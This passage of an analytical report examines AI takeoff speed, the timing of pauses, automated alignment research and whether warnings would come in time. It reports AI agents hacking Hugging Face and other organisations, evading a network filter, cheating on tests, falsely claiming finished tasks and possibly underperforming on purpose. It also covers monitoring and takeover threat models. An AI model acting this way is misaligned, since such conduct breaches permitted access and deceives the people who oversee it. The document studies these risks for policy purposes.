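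Resilience could therefore help a great deal against the first AI systems able to escape, but very little against much stronger ones. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends monitoring equipment for genetic engineering and atom-by-atom manufacturing, because many AI catastrophe scenarios rely on one or the other. Such monitoring would make takeover harder for an escaped AI and also hinder terrorists. The paper notes that lawmakers have made significant efforts on biological risks over the past year, but that it isn't clear whether any of the proposals have enough support to become policy.

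Supporters of resilience can also reply that most of these preparations are useful in every scenario. Vaccine factories help in natural pandemics, and limits on government power are worth having even if AI improves slowly. Some dangers may come before any AI is strong enough to take over by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people could use weaker AI to seize power first, since a takeover would be easier for an AI system with help from already powerful humans. Legal limits on the use of AI could be decisive at that stage.

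Preparations that help in every scenario are worth making, but they may still fail to prevent the worst one. In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect other kinds of control to help manage AI even if nobody solves alignment. The AI Futures Project's members agree about weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Luuk thinks well-designed approval steps could still stop an attacker, who would have to find a flaw, gain the access to exploit it and act before anyone responded. He concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence can find and use, restricting its access is ultimately futile and only alignment can protect people.

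## When the knowledge that safety needs will arrive

Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so the value of a delay depends heavily on what researchers would learn during it. A month's delay now would give them more time with today's models, while a month's delay just before AI became dangerous would let them study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, perhaps with AI doing much of the work. The later delay would be possible only if somebody managed to stop development in time. Supporters of an early halt and supporters of a later pause disagree partly about which delay would be more valuable.

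### Working early or late

Ord considered a similar question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in 2014, when he thought most of the danger was decades away. His main reason for waiting was that people see distant threats poorly. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

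He gave four reasons to do other kinds of work early:

- **Course setting.** Correcting a wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement.** New skills, better organisation and political influence are useful for longer if people gain them early.
- **Growth.** An early hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has many stages, and each has to finish before the next can start, so adding people at the end doesn't help much.

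Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into the first three for about a decade, and more into research on specific risks after that.

That decade ended in 2024. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If a takeoff begins in the next few years, researchers can see the threat much more clearly than they could in 2014, and new recruits have less time to do enough work to justify the effort of recruiting them. Ord's reasoning now favours more direct research. Serial depth, the factor he was least sure about, also matters more. His examples from business suggested that work done in stages needs to start at most a couple of years ahead. That is short compared with 25 years but longer than a fast takeoff.

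Ord was writing about labour, but the case for saving delay for later is stronger than the case for saving labour. A country can use up its lead over a rival only once, while a researcher who works on safety now can usually continue later.

### The case for pausing late

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for moving quickly until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. Until then, researchers can't test their ideas on the real system. Once it exists, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it might fail, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He calls the result a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade in stages:

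1. For weeks or months, safety improves very quickly.
2. For about another year, progress is still fast, but researchers have already made the easiest improvements.
3. For several years, progress is about as fast as it was before the system existed.
4. After that, it becomes very slow.

Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development before the pause to reach the windfall sooner.

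This impatience comes from counting only people now alive. Bostrom assumes a successful superintelligence could raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years, and some would die during a delay before they could benefit, so he would wait only while safety was improving quickly. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much longer delays, but might still agree that the late months are the most useful.

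Bostrom assumes this windfall, though. He chooses the rates of safety progress and then calculates the best pause for those rates. In his model, a misaligned system causes a catastrophe only when someone launches it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

Bostrom also considers what to do if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this version, researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five, but systems with risks of 10% and 20% both usually pass. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This favours a conditional rule over a fixed date, if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

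Evidence that arrives late might also persuade politicians. In 2023, one argument for conditional pauses was that clearer signs of danger would make governments willing to stop for longer, so waiting could increase the total time for research. The response to the Hugging Face attack gives this only modest support, since Kokotajlo raised his odds for Plan A just slightly afterwards.

### How much safety research AI can do

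If AI can do safety research, a short late pause could produce far more of it than a long early one. Anthropic has tested twice in 2026 whether AI can do this research.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which a strong model learned from a much weaker one. The weak model stood in for humans trying to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A training method scored 0 if the strong model ended up only as good as its teacher, and 1 if it performed as well as it possibly could.

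Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, choosing their own experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had used to develop it.

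When Anthropic tried the method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, so the result doesn't rule out the approach, but it does show that success on small models may not carry over. Some of the agents also tried to cheat. In one coding task, the strong model was supposed to learn to judge whether programs were correct, but an agent realised it could run the programs and read off the answers.

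In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a broader experiment on ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, helping with harmful requests and making unsupported claims. For each one:

1. Four AI agents surveyed earlier research.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model to behave better.
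3. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.
6. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

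The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The lowest figure was for sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief; for deception it was 82%. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved on the original model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

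The researchers also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven behaviours. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

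This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Anthropic's summary says that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but this appears to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The results are stronger evidence that AI can try many ideas cheaply than that it has better judgement than experienced researchers.

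A further test was closer to what would happen in a takeoff, when each model might have to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the measured safety gap. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten chosen behaviours. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a larger jump between generations might be much harder to manage.

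The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents reran the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck. The true rate could be higher, since this counts only the cheating that the monitors detected. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide their cheating.

Speed may be the most important limitation for policy. The agents could try so many ideas because each one needed only about half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so testing a fix would take much longer. If every trial took three days, five agents working in parallel would need about three months for 150 trials, and a fast takeoff could end before they finished. Chen and colleagues warn that because of such delays, safety might improve more slowly than capability.

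### Mistakes that people wouldn't catch

Both experiments used problems with a clear score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research doesn't have one. They worry that AIs doing this research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

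Suppose an AI model helps decide whether its successor is safe. Nobody can safely give the successor real power to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to judge it from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They also have to combine many results that may share the same flaw.

For example, suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1%. But if they always fail together because they rely on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is 10%. Someone who treated the tests as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of 100, even if the 10% figure for each test was correct.

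Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, so having a thousand of them check each other's work may add little. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but a mistake in alignment might come to light only after a misaligned superintelligence is released.

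Current models give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples.

This argument is consistent with the results of Anthropic's experiments, and it is part of why Chen and colleagues chose problems with objective scores. AI could soon do a large share of the measurable work while people still can't check its answer to the most important question, whether the next system is safe. The April experiment is relevant because, if better ways for weak models to teach strong ones worked across many subjects, developers might use them to train AI for research that people can't score. This work should start now, because people need to know whether they can trust AI's safety research before they depend on it.

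### The case for acting early

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, one critic of conditional pauses guessed that the disagreement came mainly from different views on takeoff speed. The critic agreed that it makes sense to stop at the latest point that is still likely to be safe, but saw no reason to think that point hadn't already come. An AI good enough to be a reliable general assistant might be only a small step from one that could run a company, so the world might look fairly normal until shortly before a takeoff. Once a model failed a safety test, better algorithms might soon let other developers build something equally dangerous.

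A supporter of conditional pauses replied that takeoff speed wouldn't matter if the threshold for pausing was low enough, such as a model passing 10 of 12 tasks related to copying itself. The supporter thought there was a negligible chance that a model could escape or hide its abilities before some model reached that threshold. The two roughly agreed on what to do, though not on how fast a takeoff would be.

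A low threshold makes a conditional pause safer in a fast takeoff, but it also gives up some of the benefit of waiting. The earlier development stops, the less the available models resemble the dangerous ones and the less they can help with research. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff would need such a low threshold that the conditional pause would in effect be an early pause.

Even people who expect AI to do most of the safety research can't leave everything until later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always delegate problems other than alignment to future AI. They are responding to the argument that we should prepare only for alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other preparations irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the other problems.

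They would leave a few problems for later. Advanced nanotechnology will probably arrive late in a period of rapid progress, so only a few people need to study it now. But they would start early on three kinds of work:

- **Problems that arrive before superintelligence can help.** New weapons are one example.
- **Problems with a solution that is available only for a short time.** Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and may make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last major space agreement remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
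- **Work that brings useful AI help sooner.** Collecting good data or defining a problem clearly could let AI start on it months earlier, which would be a long time in an intelligence explosion.

Treaties and new institutions can also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make governments agree much faster. The intelligence explosion in the worked example takes 17 months, which would fit within a single American presidential term, so voters might have no chance to choose who led the country through it.

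### When waiting wins: an illustration

A small model can show how these arguments depend on takeoff speed. All its numbers are invented. Compare one month of delay now, which a government can be sure of getting, with one month near the dangerous period, which has only a probability *p* of happening. If the late month is worth *k* early months, waiting is better when

p × k > 1, or p > 1/k

If a late month is worth four early ones, waiting wins only if the late pause has more than a 25% chance of happening.

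A faster takeoff changes both numbers. Suppose that, without a pause, researchers would have *W* months to study AI systems that were close to dangerous. An extra month adds about 4% to a 24-month window but 25% to a four-month one, so it is worth more when the window is short. The model sets *k* at 48/*W*, which makes a late month worth four early ones when the window lasts a year.

A short window also gives governments less time to act. Suppose they need between 3 and 18 months to recognise the danger and stop development, with every duration in that range equally likely. The late pause happens only if they finish before the window closes. If the window lasts W months, with W between 3 and 18, the probability of a late pause is (W − 3)/15.

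| Length of window | Early months that one late month is worth | Chance of a late pause needed for waiting to win | Chance that the late pause happens | Expected value of waiting, in early months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 | 50% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 18 months | 2.7 | 38% | 100% | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 4 | 25% | 60% | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 4 months | 12 | 8% | 7% | 0.8 |

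As the takeoff gets faster, the chance of success needed to justify waiting falls, but the actual chance eventually falls faster. With these numbers, acting now becomes better than waiting once the window is shorter than about 4.4 months. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff can therefore accept that late research is far more valuable and still want to stop early.

Preparation can make waiting the better choice instead of the worse one, even if the takeoff is just as fast. If governments built the means to detect danger and stop development in advance, they might cut two months from every possible response time. With a four-month window, the chance of a late pause would then rise from 7% to 20%, and the expected value of waiting would rise from 0.8 to 2.4 early months.

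The model assumes that a government can have an early pause if it wants one. For a campaigner who thinks an early pause has only a 40% chance, and that a late month is worth four early ones, waiting is at least as good if a late pause has a 10% chance or more. The case for waiting is weaker against MIRI's halt, which would continue until people had solved alignment and so wouldn't rely on anyone stopping again later. A short early pause that ended before the window opened would rely on a second stop.

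### What can start now

Different kinds of knowledge and preparation become possible at different times, and most have a part that can start now.

| What safety needs | What people can do now | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | Fix known failures and find ways to check AI's research | Seeing whether the methods work on much more capable systems |
| Measurement | Agree on definitions and record how fast AI is changing research | Learning which readings mean serious danger |
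| Verification hardware | Build, attack and install prototypes | Fixing weaknesses that more capable AI discovers |
| Law | Decide who can order a stop, on what evidence and with what right of appeal | Adjusting the thresholds |
| Public trust | Report honestly, admit mistakes and practise for emergencies | Showing that the institutions work in a real crisis |

The case for waiting is strongest for **alignment methods**, but late research also depends on earlier work. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers have no target if nobody has built a benchmark for the failure they are supposed to fix. People could prepare tests for rare or unfamiliar failures now, so that automated researchers could start work as soon as they were capable enough. Otherwise, those researchers might spend the most productive weeks of a late pause waiting for a trustworthy test.

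**Measurement** should start early, even though what the figures mean will become clearer only later, because nobody can go back and collect figures that companies never recorded. An official who learned that AI did 60% of a company's research, for example, wouldn't know whether that was alarming without knowing how quickly the share had grown.

The case for starting early is even simpler for **verification hardware**. Plan A's monitoring equipment is perhaps a year or two away, and engineers would then have to install it. A government that ordered it at the start of the worked example might not receive it until progress was already several times faster, or until the period was over.

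A legislature can act now to create the power to stop training runs, and let an agency set the threshold for using it later, when more is known. If the legislature waited to learn the right threshold first, the knowledge might come too late to use.

Public trust is hard to create quickly, because people judge an institution by its record. An agency that had published accurate reports for years, and had said so when there was no emergency, would be more believable when it announced one. It would also need that trust after a pause, to convince the public and rival governments that the new safety evidence was good enough to restart development.

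## Whether warning would come in time and be acted on

A late pause helps only if somebody calls it before the takeoff is over. People would have to notice that AI was speeding up its own development and persuade those with the power to stop it, who would then have to act. The incidents of 2026 give a first idea of how long this takes.

### The fire alarm argument

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people wouldn't agree on the danger until it was too late. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

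Yudkowsky thinks the students had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected no equivalent for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at intellectual work), because people could explain away any sign short of AGI itself. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, part of what people learned was that chess was easier than they had thought.

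He also argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he ran one three years later. People outside the leading project have even less information to go on.

Katja Grace (2021) replied that people rarely escape danger this way, even in fires. When experimenters reran the smoke study with a fire alarm ringing, the person sitting with actors still didn't leave. Grace thinks concern usually grows through accumulating evidence, argument, and a few people willing to risk embarrassment early. A summary of her essay *Beyond fire alarms* lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the risks people came to take seriously without any single moment of alarm.

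Events since then support Grace's view on embarrassment. In 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called for a slower pace, and more than a thousand employees signed a letter about it. They now worry more about competitors than about being ridiculed. But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disputing the signs, since experts still disagree about whether today's automation is leading to an intelligence explosion. Grace's answer is also less reassuring in a fast takeoff, because concern about an intelligence explosion might have only months to build, while concern about the climate has had decades.

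### Automation figures as an alarm

If no warning comes on its own, people could try to build a warning system. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the best signal would be measured productivity inside AI companies, where a feedback loop would show up first. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, describes her proposals.

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes, but Cotra would rather know what share of code changes AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews, because people have little involvement in those changes. She would also track how much authority over higher-level decisions companies give AI, and run more randomised trials of whether it speeds up work. Trials so far have had conflicting results. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, while a later one suggested a speedup but had problems with its method.

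Cotra also wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. Companies now usually publish scores when they release a model, so one could keep a much better model secret. Quarterly reports would be a big improvement in a slow takeoff, but there would be only about two during a six-month takeoff, and a one-month takeoff could begin and end between reports.

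People disagree about who should see the figures. Earlier proposals favoured confidential reports to governments, partly to protect trade secrets. Cotra doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could interpret the evidence fast enough, or raise an alarm that others would believe. She compares this to governments trying to contain COVID-19 if only they had seen the case data. She seems right to doubt that others would believe the alarm, but publishing some figures would also show rival companies and states how to catch up. A government could publish the share of research that AI does while keeping its details confidential.

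Better figures might not settle the argument. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automated research. Its report concluded that people who expect acceleration and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both can fit the same new data into their view. It may therefore be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out. Chan and colleagues, who want companies to report on the onset of an intelligence explosion, admit that the term is tricky to define precisely.

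This is a good reason to decide in advance what a given measurement would mean. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) recommends that companies start measuring early warning signs immediately, and pause if the signs appear before certain protections are in place. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings because they have already been told to. An automation threshold could work the same way if companies and officials had agreed on it and practised the response.

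Any threshold would produce some false alarms, which matter a lot when the response is to stop an industry. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an explosion begins in a given year, and that an alarm detects 90% of explosions but also goes off in 10% of the years without one. Out of 100 years, it would go off in nine with an explosion and nine without, so a leader who heard it would face even odds that it was real. At those odds, a short, reversible pause could easily be worthwhile, but destroying data centres probably wouldn't be.

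### The instruments in late 2026

The best-known outside measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives a model tasks that people have also done, and estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of frontier models has recently doubled about every four months.

METR has been running out of tasks that are hard enough. In early 2026, it reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Estimates above that length therefore depend heavily on a few results.

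*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which would take about 15 months at the recent pace. The uncertainty in this one estimate therefore spans nearly as much time as the whole takeoff in the worked example. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

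Cheating makes the readings worse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated three horizons:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure;
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap that would take about a year and a half to cross at the recent pace. Because METR has limited staff, it may also publish results some time after a model's release or skip the model entirely, as it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

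Harder tasks help with some of this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newest evaluation. It adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. If automated research is held back by the difficulty of choosing good research questions, this result is more reassuring than any time horizon. Longer tasks may not help for long, however. Cotra, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 448* (2026), wonders whether the idea of a time horizon breaks down once tasks take several weeks of full-time work.

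The companies' own figures are more direct evidence, but outsiders can rarely check them. One exception is METR's November study of Anthropic, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Newsroom America describes the published version as heavily redacted, so most readers have to trust METR's judgement, though that is still better than having to trust Anthropic's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the world lacks real-time indicators that would warn of rapid gains, and suggests that companies build shared models of how far they have automated their research.

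Some of the evidence points to slower progress than the benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in messy real work, and that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has released less detail. If Naam is right, an alarm based on benchmarks could go off years early. If an intelligence explosion did begin, though, people would have the best chance of seeing it in the kind of internal data he uses.

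A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, or do badly on purpose, which casts some doubt on Astra's clean record in OpenAI's hacking tests. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. That doesn't show that the agents were hiding any ability, but it makes low scores less reassuring.

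Measuring how much a model automates its developer's research is more robust to deception by the model than testing its abilities directly. A model could deliberately fail an evaluator's research task, but if it then did the same work for its developer, the developer's productivity would rise. If it held back there too, it wouldn't be speeding up research. Productivity figures would still miss a dangerous ability that the model never used at work, and a company could falsify them.

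### How quickly people responded in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had full access to its own agents' records, but it didn't work out that the agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

Warning took much longer in another case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. Anthropic also had delays. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April.

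The table shows what percentage of a takeoff would pass during each of these and other delays, for takeoffs of three lengths.

| From | To | Delay | Two years | Six months | One month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent evades a network filter in training, 20 September | OpenAI announces a wide pause, by 25 September | Up to 5 days | Under 1% | 3% | 17% |
| Hugging Face attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI identifies its agents, 20 July | 9 days | 1% | 5% | 30% |
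| OpenAI identifies its agents, 20 July | OpenAI announces a training pause, 18 August | 29 days | 4% | 16% | 97% |
| Hugging Face attack begins, 11 July | METR and Redwood publish their findings, 26 August | 46 days | 6% | 25% | Already over |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | Companies sign the White House accord, 29 September | 75 days | 10% | 41% | Already over |
| Agent opens Australian files, 18 June | OpenAI tells the government, 10 September | 84 days | 12% | 46% | Already over |
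| Earliest break-in by a Claude model, April | Anthropic discloses it, 30 July | 3 to 4 months | 12 to 16% | 50 to 66% | Already over |

The accord is voluntary and had causes besides the attack, so 75 days is a very optimistic estimate of how fast a government can make rules.

Percentages of time also understate the problem late in an intelligence explosion. At ten times the starting pace, a delay of 84 days would allow more progress than two years at the starting pace.

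The delays in a takeoff might be longer than these. Hugging Face, as the victim, could notice the break-in and complain, but an intelligence explosion inside a company might at first look like ordinary good progress by its research team. Companies have learned from the incidents, and OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving urgent alerts would probably bring a repeat of July's attack to light faster. However, a rule for spotting misbehaving agents won't necessarily reveal that well-behaved ones are accelerating research.

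### What made the companies pause

The companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026, without waiting for a government order:

- **OpenAI, August.** On 7 August, after warning that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August it announced that, following the Hugging Face attack, it had also paused reinforcement learning meant for models it planned to release, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.
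- **Anthropic, August.** A month after disclosing the break-ins by Claude, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused the riskier environments in which it trains models by reinforcement learning, for several weeks.
- **OpenAI, September.** An agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

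The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), an article about Chan and colleagues' warning, also mentions the pause.

These pauses are good evidence that a frontier company can stop valuable work within days, but weaker evidence that it would stop an intelligence explosion. Each followed misbehaviour or a dangerous hacking ability, rather than a finding that research had become too fast, and fixing a filter or adding a monitor was a plausible remedy. A company that paused because its research was too fast would be giving up its biggest advantage over its rivals, with no obvious repair to make before it could start again. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September also depended on its own confidence,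 much like its earlier safety decisions.

### What could still work in each takeoff

If officials learned about automation from quarterly reports, a change would happen, on average, about 45 days before the next report. If it then took nine days to confirm the cause and 29 to announce a pause, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, 83 days would pass before anything stopped. By then, a two-year takeoff would have 21 months left, a six-month takeoff would have a little over three, and a one-month takeoff would have ended weeks earlier.

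| Length of takeoff | What people could still start | What would have to exist already |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | An emergency law, auditors inside companies, a simple ban on training that other states could check | Equipment to verify complicated training rules, new vaccine factories |
| Six months | Company pauses, orders under existing law, talks through existing channels | Pacing laws, trained inspectors, agreed thresholds |
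| One month | Stops that staff have rehearsed or software triggers automatically | Nearly everything, including a decision about who gives the order |

The two-year row rests on optimistic assumptions about politics. Governments would need to spend the first months writing rules, and a treaty might well take longer than two years even if everyone wanted one. But in two years a legislature could pass a law and correct it, while in six months it would probably get only one attempt, and only if someone had already drafted the law.

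A compute floor or an age rule for research models could still help in the six-month case if it were already law, since officials would only have to tighten it. It would help far less if it were still a proposal. For the one-month case, Chan and colleagues' suggestion of rehearsed procedures for pausing particular research jobs seems more useful than any report. If such a procedure cut the delay from 83 days to five, 25 days of the month would remain. That isn't long enough to solve alignment, but the pause could last beyond the month.

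Building resilience also takes a minimum amount of time. A government could expand a payment system or train more emergency staff in two years, but in one month people would have to rely on the stockpiles and backup systems they had when the takeoff began.

### War games

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments run war games of an intelligence explosion, and cite exercises by RAND, the AI Futures Project and Intelligence Rising. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and companies developing advanced AI. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games they had run over four years and found that races between players were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

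This gives some support to both sides. Players cooperate when they see the danger, and a crisis can change their positions quickly. But agreements improvised during a race tend to be fragile, which is a reason to negotiate the basic terms earlier.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its *AI 2027* scenario. In that scenario, as Mogensen and Stockton recount, the leading company gets so far ahead that it can keep its best systems secret and release products only slightly better than its competitors'. The public sees steady progress while a takeoff is already under way. Warning could plausibly fail this way, but the scenario doesn't establish how likely that is.

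War games are weak evidence of whether people would notice a takeoff, because the players know that the game is about one. The designers also choose how fast AI improves. A more informative exercise would use real officials, give them the ambiguous reports they would receive in practice, and not tell them whether a takeoff was happening. The organisers could then measure how long it took to find someone with the authority to act, and count how often officials stopped harmless research.

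### Whether political will would appear in time

People who expect governments to act point out that they can move quickly after a shock. Many governments closed schools and businesses within weeks in early 2020, although most had prepared badly for a pandemic. Nuclear accidents have also slowed reactor construction more than their measured harm seems to justify. An AI accident might have a similar effect even if it provided little evidence about the risk of extinction.

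Concern about AI could also grow for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. If many people lost their jobs to AI, they might support limits on it. A takeoff might also produce several warnings before the final one. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking or mathematics long before it surpassed humans generally, which would give society more time to respond.

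Yudkowsky's *law of continued failure* implies that a government that handles today's warnings badly will probably handle the next one badly too. He argues that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number won't suddenly become competent when thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it's too strong as a law. Early 2020 is a partial counterexample, since governments that had ignored years of warnings about pandemics still took drastic action, though they made many mistakes.

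A bigger difficulty is that people would disagree about what caused a shock. After a serious AI attack, some would blame the model, while others would blame hackers, a careless company or China. Someone who blamed China might want American companies to go faster, so that better AI could defend against the next attack. A government that came to believe in superintelligence might also want to go faster, to get such a powerful technology first. Alerting a government to AI's power could therefore make the race worse, especially if the government didn't also believe that it could lose control.

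The response to the Hugging Face attack was similarly mixed. The attack drew political attention within weeks. Within three months, leading companies had asked for a slower pace, OpenAI had paused training twice, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. That is much faster than climate politics has moved. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and no binding limits on American companies followed.

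COVID is probably the best precedent for a quick response. Daily figures for cases and deaths were public, most people agreed that a virus was causing them, and public health officials already had legal powers to order closures. For an intelligence explosion, by contrast, the relevant figures are mostly private, experts disagree about what they mean, and nobody is sure who could order a stop. Before any crisis, governments could require disclosure of the figures and settle who has the authority to order a stop. The disagreement among experts will be harder to resolve, so officials will probably have to act while some respected scientists still say that nothing unusual is happening.
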